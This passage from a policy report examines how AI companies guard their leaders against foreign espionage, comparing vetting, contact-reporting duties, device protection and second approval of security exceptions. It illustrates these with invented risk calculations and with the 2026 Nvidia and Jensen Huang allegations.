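A check intrudes more on the leader when the contact is more private. Few people mind if the company looks into a new supplier. A check on a new romantic partner is far more intrusive, for the partner as well as the leader, and leaders who expect one may stop mentioning new partners. A company could limit the first step to searching its own records and public business registers, and go further only if it finds a reason to.

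### A confidential way to report an approach

A confidential reporting channel costs very little. A leader who has had an odd conversation tells a named person, who decides whether to look into it, and nobody else needs to know. This could stop cultivation before the leader has anything embarrassing to hide, and it weakens blackmail. Staff with security clearances are legally required to report some contacts, but the company has to set its own rules for everyone else.

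For a chief executive, the named person should be someone other than a subordinate, preferably an independent director or an outside lawyer. This person cannot promise complete secrecy, because some reports will reveal a crime or a danger to other people. The company should explain these limits before anyone uses the channel. Assistants and drivers need the channel too, because they may notice that a leader's friend is suspicious long before the leader does.

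Reporting rules and channels are not enough if people ignore them. Nvidia already required its senior managers to report relationships, but by its own account they did not comply.

### What AI companies have built

AI companies are hiring people who used to do this work for governments. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports figures that Reuters compiled in November 2026 from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work so far that year, compared with 14 in 2025 and 9 in 2024. OpenAI had hired 22, up from 9 in 2025, and Nvidia had hired 16. Most salaries for these jobs were between $200,000 and $500,000.

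If all 33 of Anthropic's new staff earn salaries in that range, their pay totals between $6.6 million and $16.5 million a year. The company spent about $4.1 million on security and private flights for the two Amodeis in 2025. Anthropic may therefore be spending more on counterintelligence than on guarding its two most prominent leaders, though its pay disclosures include only the spending on the leaders.

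The hiring figures give some indication of effort, but they do not show how many of the new staff work on leaders' security, how many earlier hires have left, or whether anyone has caught a spy. They may also partly reflect company growth, since a fast-growing company hires more people of every kind. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a risk management firm, told Reuters that demand exceeds the supply of people with relevant experience, so the later hires may be less experienced than the first.

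Constantin, relying on the Financial Times, describes some of what these people do. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, has been its head of corporate security since August 2025. OpenAI's offices have turnstiles, "tented spaces", and different access rules for private and public meeting rooms. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff for "internal risk" roles, in which they monitor its own employees. Since 2018, Google has used an AI system called Facade to look for suspicious patterns in employees' activity and in the documents they open, according to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026).

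Most of these measures protect the company from its staff and visitors, and protect leaders only indirectly. A system that flags unusual document access would be well suited to catching another case like Leon Ding's, but it would be unlikely to detect a policy chief who reveals sensitive information over dinner.

In the one public success, OpenAI's own countermeasures team found the recorder in the executives' conference room, Tuddenham reports. If prosecutors are right that investigators later found dozens of recordings, the team found the device late, but without the search it might still be there.

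Companies may also get help from the government. Military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, but some executives say the assistance is often one-sided, according to *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026). That may be one reason to hire former officials, who know which people in government to contact.

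### Training on romantic approaches

OpenAI has used some of its training sessions to warn staff about honey traps, according to the Wall Street Journal. dpa-AFX's *Presse* (2026), a German summary of the Journal's report, says employees also learn that someone may offer them money for trade secrets or eavesdrop on them in cafés. The company advises them not to wear its logo outdoors or leave information on office whiteboards, in case a spy has recruited a cleaner. Staff at other large AI companies hear similar warnings.

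In one case from the training, as relayed by The Korea Daily, Russian intelligence tried to entrap American diplomats by sending women with champagne to their hotel rooms, and later other women and then men. Turning down the first approach may not end the attempts, because a patient service can learn from a refusal and try again with someone different.

The example is a less useful guide to how a leader might meet a spy. A stranger at the door with a bottle of champagne would arouse far more suspicion than a customer the leader had known for a year and met many times on business, as Jensen Huang had reason to meet executives from Megaspeed. The reports do not show whether OpenAI's executives and directors take the same training as its staff, or whether the training has changed how anyone behaves.

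### When the leader outranks the security team

Every part of the programme depends on the leader's cooperation. A manager will follow up with an engineer who refuses to hand in a loan laptop, but if the chief executive refuses, the security officer has to decide whether to argue with the person who controls the security department's budget.

Such refusals fit Peter Warmka's remark to Sataua that many executives think some security rules do not apply to them. Executives have an incentive to ignore a rule because its inconvenience is immediate, while the harm from ignoring it is uncertain and may never become visible.

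More training may not solve the problem Eric O'Neill raised, that a leader can be too emotionally invested to listen to a warning. Such a leader could know all the warning signs and still be sure that a particular friend is an exception.

One remedy is to have the security chief report to the board about anything that concerns a senior leader. The chief executive could still direct the security chief's daily work, as at Anthropic when its security chief reported to Dario Amodei. But a committee of independent directors would set the security chief's pay and have to approve any dismissal. It would also meet the security chief regularly without the chief executive, so that a request from the security chief to talk privately would not in itself look like an accusation.

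This arrangement also has drawbacks. A leader who no longer controls what the security chief tells the board may tell them less. A careless or vindictive security chief could ruin an executive with a rumour. A single warning sign usually has an innocent explanation, so the company should write down in advance what justifies a discreet check and what justifies telling the committee. Directors can be targets as well, which is a reason to use a committee instead of a single director.

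O'Neill's problem calls for an agreement made before any particular person is involved. A chief executive could name two people they trust to question a relationship. The chief executive could also agree to keep work devices away from the person being checked, and not to approve security exceptions alone, while a check is under way. They could keep this agreement without believing the warning. Most leaders would probably find it easier to sign when they have nobody in mind.

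Nvidia announced on November 23, 2026, that it had formed a National Security and Export Control Committee made up only of independent directors. The committee will have lawyers and advisers with national security experience. Nvidia is also looking for a chief compliance officer, who will report to a separate board committee. These changes give somebody other than Jensen Huang responsibility for the risks, but the announcement does not mention who the security team reports to or any new rules on leaders' personal contacts.

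Reporting security concerns to the board works only if the board is willing to act on them. Nvidia's directors reinstated Huang within days of saying they did not intend to, while their own investigation was still open. CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said* (2026) reports that one prominent governance expert saw a "lack of courage" in the decision. The directors said they were satisfied with his candour and had reassurance from the government, so they may have judged the evidence correctly. But they were also under heavy pressure from investors and the president, and a security chief would have to expect similar pressure if a warning concerned a leader the company could hardly do without.

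At a company with a controlling shareholder, the board may be even weaker. Meta's proxy statement describes Zuckerberg as chief executive and controlling shareholder. A security chief who raised a concern about him with the directors would be appealing to people whose seats depend largely on his votes.

### The missing evidence on results

The filings, news reports and former officials that describe these programmes cite no controlled or before-and-after study of whether the programmes reduce spying on leaders. The case for each measure rests on how it works and on experience with individual incidents. That is enough for some measures, such as issuing a loan phone with no old messages on it to steal. It is much less clear that briefings make leaders more discreet, or that leaders will use a reporting channel when it matters.

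A good trial would need more leaders than the industry has. Suppose that a spy service compromises 5% of unprotected leaders over five years and that a programme halves this to 2.5%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, a study would need about 900 leaders with the programme and 900 without it. That assumes investigators discover every case. If they discover only half, the study would need about 1,850 in each group.

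Comparing the number of known cases before and after a programme begins could be misleading, because a good programme also finds more of the cases that exist. Suppose a group of companies had ten compromised leaders and knew about two of them. If a programme reduced the true number to five and its staff discovered three of those, known cases would rise by half even though spying had fallen by half.

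Companies could test parts of a programme more easily. They could hire actors to approach leaders at conferences with the kinds of questions a spy would ask, then count how many leaders answered and how many reported the approach. They could choose at random which leaders to brief first, so that they could fairly compare briefed and unbriefed leaders. The leaders would have to agree beforehand to some test during the year, without knowing when. The University of California San Diego trial tested training in a similar way, using fake phishing messages, and its disappointing results are a good reason to test briefings before relying on them.

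## Vetting and protection compared, attack by attack

There are no trial results to rank the defences, so this section compares four measures by how each one works against each kind of attack. Entry vetting is a government check before a leader takes up a post. Reporting duties require leaders to report contacts for as long as they hold the post. Protection includes secure logins, managed phones, guards, loan devices and briefings before trips. Second approval means that no leader can grant a security exception alone. This makes leaders less valuable to a spy service that has reached them, though no harder to reach.

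| Attack | Entry vetting | Duty to report contacts | Protection and travel measures | Second approval of exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivation | Slight | Moderate | Slight | Strong against exceptions, none against talk |
| Phishing and impersonation | None | Slight | Strong against stolen logins | Strong against fake orders |
| Compromised devices | None | Slight | Moderate | Strong against approvals by phone, none against listening |
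| Foreign travel | Slight | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

### Reasons for the ratings

Entry vetting does little against cultivation, because most of it begins after the leader's appointment. A duty to report can reveal a relationship while it is still developing, if the leader complies. Guards and hardware keys hardly help against a spy the leader chooses to meet socially, though a briefing may help a little. Requiring a second approval stops a false friend from using the leader's trust to obtain a faster data connection, but it doesn't affect what the leader says.

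Vetting has no effect on phishing, because people with clean records also click on convincing emails. Reporting helps slightly, because when a leader mentions a strange invitation, the security team can warn other people who received it. Passkeys and hardware keys defeat most fake login pages. They don't stop an impostor who phones an employee in the chief executive's voice, but if a request needs a second person's approval, even a perfect imitation provides only one of the two approvals.

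Vetting is also irrelevant to a zero-click attack on a phone. Reporting contacts helps only if someone has handled the device and the leader reports that person. Prompt updates, Lockdown Mode and loan devices block many attacks, but not one that uses a flaw the manufacturer doesn't know about. If exceptions need a second person's approval, an attacker who controls the leader's phone cannot use it to grant one, but can still listen to every meeting.

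A vetting questionnaire shows where a leader has traveled and whom they know there. This may reveal existing leverage over them, but it cannot protect them on future trips. Leaders who report trips in advance can be warned of risks. Loan devices limit what a border officer can copy, but they don't prevent someone from bugging the hotel room. Requiring a second person's approval also protects leaders from pressure abroad, because they can truthfully tell a host that they can't grant the request alone.

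### Making second approval work

A security analyst who countersigns the chief executive's requests must be willing to refuse their boss. A safer approver is someone whose pay and job the requester doesn't control, such as an independent director when the requester is the chief executive. The approver should also hear the reason for the exception from the people who will use it, because a leader deceived by a partner company will sincerely repeat the partner's story.

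Each exception should name the system, the people and the end date. Without end dates, small exceptions add up to a large one. A shared log would let the security team notice if the same partner asked for five exceptions in a year.

In the earlier illustration, letting a leader grant exceptions alone raised the chance of a weights theft through that leader from 0.0015 to 0.0090. Requiring a second person's approval would remove that increase if the rule always worked. It would also deter an intelligence service from trying, but only if the service knew about the rule. The rule is therefore worth publishing, even though companies usually have good reason to keep security arrangements secret.

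The measure doesn't stop a leader from underfunding the security team, which requires no exception. An approver may also approve requests without checking them, and an attacker who invents a plausible project may deceive both the leader and the approver.

Nvidia's new board committee on national security and export controls is a partial outside check on its chief executive. On November 17, while Jensen Huang was out of office, Nvidia said its national security and trade compliance teams would report to both the committee and the interim chief executive. The committee will meet at least quarterly, partly without management. Nvidia did not say whether anyone must approve the chief executive's security exceptions. According to Morales (2026), in *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*, the holders of three new posts, including a chief security officer,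 will report to the chief executive, who is Huang again.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that each year a leader has a 2% risk of successful cultivation, a 5% risk of successful phishing and a 3% risk of a compromised device, and that vetting cuts the cultivation risk by a fifth while protection halves the other two. All these numbers are invented. The calculation leaves out travel, which mostly makes cultivation and device attacks easier, because counting it separately would count some attacks twice.

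Vetting removes 2% × 0.2 = 0.4 percentage points of each leader's annual risk. Protection removes 5% × 0.5 + 3% × 0.5 = 4 points, ten times as much. Among 100 leaders, protection would prevent four incidents a year, while vetting would prevent one every two and a half years.

But the incidents are not equally harmful, and a cultivated leader may do far more damage than a stolen mailbox. The next table shows how much harm each measure prevents per 100 leaders each year. The unit is the harm from one stolen mailbox, and a compromised device also counts as one unit.

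| Harm from one cultivated leader | Vetting prevents | Protection prevents | Better measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mailbox | 0.4 | 4 | Protection, by 10 times |
| 10 mailboxes | 4 | 4 | Equal |
| 50 mailboxes | 20 | 4 | Vetting, by 5 times |

The ranking changes at exactly ten. Below that, protection prevents more harm, and above it, vetting does.

Several plausible changes to the assumptions would raise the threshold, which favours protection. In the earlier example, a one-off entry check caught only about 5% of cases over five years, so a reduction of a fifth depends on continuous vetting. With a reduction of 5%, vetting would overtake protection only if a cultivated leader did more harm than 40 stolen mailboxes. With the reduction back at a fifth, the threshold would be 25 if a compromised phone, because of its microphone, did as much harm as five mailboxes. It would be 20 if, instead,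 briefings and a confidential reporting channel also prevented a tenth of cultivation.

Other changes favour vetting. A capable service may get past many of a company's defences, and if protection reduced phishing and device attacks by only a quarter, the threshold would fall to five. It would also fall to five if cultivation were twice as common.

Second approval reduces the harm a cultivated leader can do, rather than the risk that a leader is cultivated. Suppose that a cultivated leader is as harmful as 50 stolen mailboxes, and that 40 of the 50 come from security exceptions that lead to stolen weights. If second approval blocks three-quarters of those exceptions, the harm falls from 50 to 20. Among 100 leaders, with two cultivated each year, it prevents 2 × 30 = 60 mailboxes' worth of harm, three times as much as vetting. Vetting would then prevent 8 instead of 20, because the leaders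 it keeps out could do less damage. So the case for vetting is strongest at companies where leaders can override security alone, and such a company could fix much of the problem by requiring second approval, without the government's help.

### What the measures might have done at Nvidia

The allegations about Alice Huang remain unproved, so applying the comparison to Nvidia can only mean asking what each measure might have done if the officials' suspicion of her is correct.

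An entry check would almost certainly have missed her. Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993, and he testified that he was in "sporadic" communication with her from late 2023 until a few months before the hearing, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways from Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the Republican majority. He also said he had held a security clearance at various times, so the government had presumably investigated him at least once, but no investigation before late 2023 could have found this contact.

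A duty to report contacts could have helped more, and Huang may already have had one. The House Foreign Affairs Committee says he had affairs while he held a clearance and could not recall whether he had received the training that normally comes with one. Two days later, he told senators that he had never reported the relationship with Alice Huang, according to *Nvidia CEO says he never reported affair that raised Chinese spying concerns* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026).

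He testified that his lawyers had advised him not to report it. CIA director John Ratcliffe said clearance holders would have to disclose such ties (Sinkewicz, 2026, *CIA director pressed on Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's security clearance, China concerns*). Whether Huang broke a rule depends on the terms and dates of his clearance, which are not public.

If Jensen Huang had reported the relationship, the government might have learned little about Alice Huang, whom it was reportedly already watching. But officials would have had an occasion to warn him, and the relationship would have been less useful for blackmail. The Associated Press' *Jensen Huang faces bruising questions at contentious Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he did not tell his board about the affair. If he had, directors could have kept him out of decisions about sales to her employer, as they would for any conflict of interest,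 without deciding whether she was a spy.

A Nvidia check on her identity would have raised no concern, but a deeper check might have turned up the government's interest in Megaspeed, depending on when Nvidia ran it. Huang told the House committees that he did not know what checks Nvidia had run on her or Megaspeed, and that the general counsel was responsible for checking customers. So a worrying result might have gone to the lawyers but not to Huang, and he would have kept meeting her.

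A personal warning from the government would probably have had the best chance of changing Huang's behaviour. He testified that he was unaware of the FBI's public warnings about Chinese spying, but a warning about one named person would have been much harder to miss. The FBI could have given it whether or not he held a clearance. However, it could have prevented only what came after it, and when officials first suspected her is not public.

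Travel rules might have protected Huang's devices. The Republican summary says that the phone and computer she could reach in China held sensitive, nonpublic information about Nvidia. A loan laptop would have held less of this information, and an examination after the trip might have shown whether anyone had tampered with it. Huang has since returned his old devices to Nvidia. When a senator asked whether the Senate could have them for a forensic investigation, he said he would "love to cooperate", according to the Associated Press' *NVIDIA CEO faces Senate hearing over spy scandal* (2026).

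His clearance ended when he resigned and had not been restored by December 4, according to three sources in CBS News' *Jensen Huang said he wasn't sure if he still has security clearance* (2026). If they are right, he now runs Nvidia without access to classified information and presumably without the reporting duties that came with his clearance. Removing a chief executive's clearance protects the government's secrets, but he keeps all his authority at the company, and officials may know less about his contacts.

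### Support for clearances and for company programmes

No prominent official or expert appears to have publicly proposed that every leader of an AI developer hold a clearance. Some have come close to asking for continuing government supervision. Senator Tim Scott asked at the December 3 hearing whether companies could hold America's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight", according to Hendrix. Scott was talking about companies and did not propose a check on each leader.

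Clearances carry legal force, which is the best argument for them apart from the classified warnings they let leaders receive. A leader who ignores a company rule answers only to a board that may not want to lose them.

Steven Cash, a former CIA lawyer and intelligence officer, wants Congress to find out whether the existing rules worked before anyone extends them. In *A Security Clearance, a CEO, and Unanswered Questions* (2026), he asks which agency granted Huang's clearance, why Huang needed it, and whether anyone made an exception for him. Cash also describes a government review of foreign ownership, control or influence at companies that do classified work. If a foreign investor could sway the company's decisions, officials can limit the investor's rights or require a proxy agreement. This review addresses the danger of a compromised leader more directly than a personal clearance does,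 because it examines who can influence decisions as well as who can see secrets.

Michael Evanoff, a former State Department security chief whose current employer sells security equipment, puts more of the responsibility on companies. He told Tuddenham that AI firms lack the "security muscle memory" of the aerospace and defence industries. He wants companies whose work has national security implications to vet job candidates themselves by checking their backgrounds, finances and social media, sometimes with a polygraph as well, and to repeat the financial screening after hiring.

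Company programmes need information that only governments have. At the July hearing on spying, Frank Cilluffo and H.R. McMaster called for a bigger government counterintelligence effort. Defense One reported that the White House had told agencies to help protect advanced AI but had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for it, as it had for quantum technology. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, told the committee that AI could help detect human spying by doing analysis that people cannot. More government effort would help whether or not leaders held clearances, so this testimony does not settle the choice between vetting and protection.

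### Fears about talent and political pressure

Vetting could drive away people AI companies need. An article in Just Security cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The article warns that treating every foreign national as a presumed risk would push talent towards competitors, including China. It is about technical staff, but many AI founders are also foreign-born or foreign-educated. Clearances normally require citizenship, so requiring every leader to hold one could keep some founders from running their own companies.

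Others fear that politicians would misuse the power to decide. Miles Taylor, an official in the first Trump administration who became a critic, says the president revoked dozens of opponents' clearances, including his own and those of Joe Biden and Hillary Clinton. In *I criticized Trump and lost my clearance*, Taylor (2026) contrasts this with the treatment of Huang. Taylor is openly partisan, and he says in his title that Huang kept his clearance, which CBS News' sources contradicted the same day. But the revocations are still a good reason for an AI company to hesitate before making its chief executive's job depend on a clearance.

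Political pressure can also protect a leader. The administration vouched for Huang while the president was campaigning for his return, and Attorney General Todd Blanche did not say whether federal investigators had interviewed him, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang still has security clearance, sources say* (2026). Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, asked whether anyone had told officials not to investigate because of Trump's relationship with Huang, but offered no evidence that anyone had (Mollenkamp, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*, 2026). Still, a board that relies on the government's verdict has to consider that the government may want to keep a friend in place or remove a critic.

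### Middle courses

A company could require leaders to report foreign contacts without making them hold clearances. The rule would have to be narrow, since the head of a global company may meet hundreds of foreigners a year and nobody could usefully read a report on each. It could cover any foreigner who has met the leader privately more than twice, has an intimate relationship with the leader, or asks for secrecy. Nvidia's experience suggests the rule would also need a penalty, such as the loss of part of a share award.

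If leaders reported their contacts to the government instead of to their company, analysts could compare them across companies. But officials would hold a file on each leader's private life, which hackers could steal and politicians could misuse. As a compromise, the company could keep the full reports and send the FBI only the names of contacts it was unsure about.

The government could also give security clearances to two people at each company, such as the security chief and one independent director. Officials could then deliver a classified warning about the chief executive to someone the chief executive cannot dismiss. Each person would need a government sponsor, which might be possible under the partnerships the White House offered in June.

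An AI company's board could also adapt the resolution that excludes a director from classified contracts. Its version could state that the finance chief, policy chief and outside directors have no individual power over exceptions that affect the weights. Those leaders would then need less vetting, because an intelligence service would gain less by compromising them. The company could adopt this resolution without government approval.

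Some compromises need new legislation. Just Security suggests that Congress override California's limits on background checks for a few clearly defined sensitive AI jobs and leave them in place for everyone else. If the definition covered only people who can move the weights, it would leave out a chief executive who can order someone else to move them.

### Whether the White House accord covers leaders

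The voluntary accord that six companies signed in September could in theory add a check on leaders. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord's internal controls include monitoring what the models can do.

On December 3, the companies and the administration's task force agreed on deadlines for the accord's four main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies must hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that board reviews also have January dates.

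It is not yet clear whether the standards will cover leaders. The controls described so far concern models' behaviour and abilities, not executives' contacts, phones or trips. But financial auditors treat senior managers' ability to override controls as a risk at every company they examine. If the AI standards borrow that idea, they could require a second approval when a leader sets aside a security rule, and an auditor could check the log of approvals. They would be much less likely to require leaders to report their friendships. A company could ignore either requirement without breaking the law, although an auditor's criticism might embarrass it.

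### Operations that nobody detects

Known cases are an unreliable guide to choosing measures, because phishing leaves emails that a security company can count, while cultivation often leaves no record. At the yearly risks given earlier, 100 leaders would average two cases of cultivation, five of phishing and three of compromised devices a year. If investigators discovered 10% of the cultivation, 80% of the phishing and 30% of the device attacks, known cases would average 0.2, 4 and 0.9 a year. Cultivation would make up about 4% of known cases but 20% of all cases, so a company that divided its budget according to known cases would spend too little on preventing it.

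The bias does not prove that many leaders are secretly compromised. Suppose that 100 leaders serve for five years and no proven case of cultivation emerges. If investigators would discover one case in ten, the true rate could be as high as 6% a year before the chance of finding no cases fell below 5%. Finding none would fit the assumed 2%, but it would fit 0.1% or zero at least as well. The choice between vetting and protection depends heavily on this rate, which known cases can barely narrow down.

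Defectors and opened archives correct some of the bias, but often decades late. Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist who defected to Britain in 1992, brought notes that led to the public exposure of Melita Norwood, a secretary who had passed British atomic secrets to Moscow. She was 87 when she was exposed, and Britain never prosecuted her.

Known cases are more useful for showing how an attack works than how often it happens, since others may remain hidden. The theft of Microsoft executives' email showed that a forgotten test account can lead to leaders' mailboxes. A company can close that route without knowing how often spies use it.
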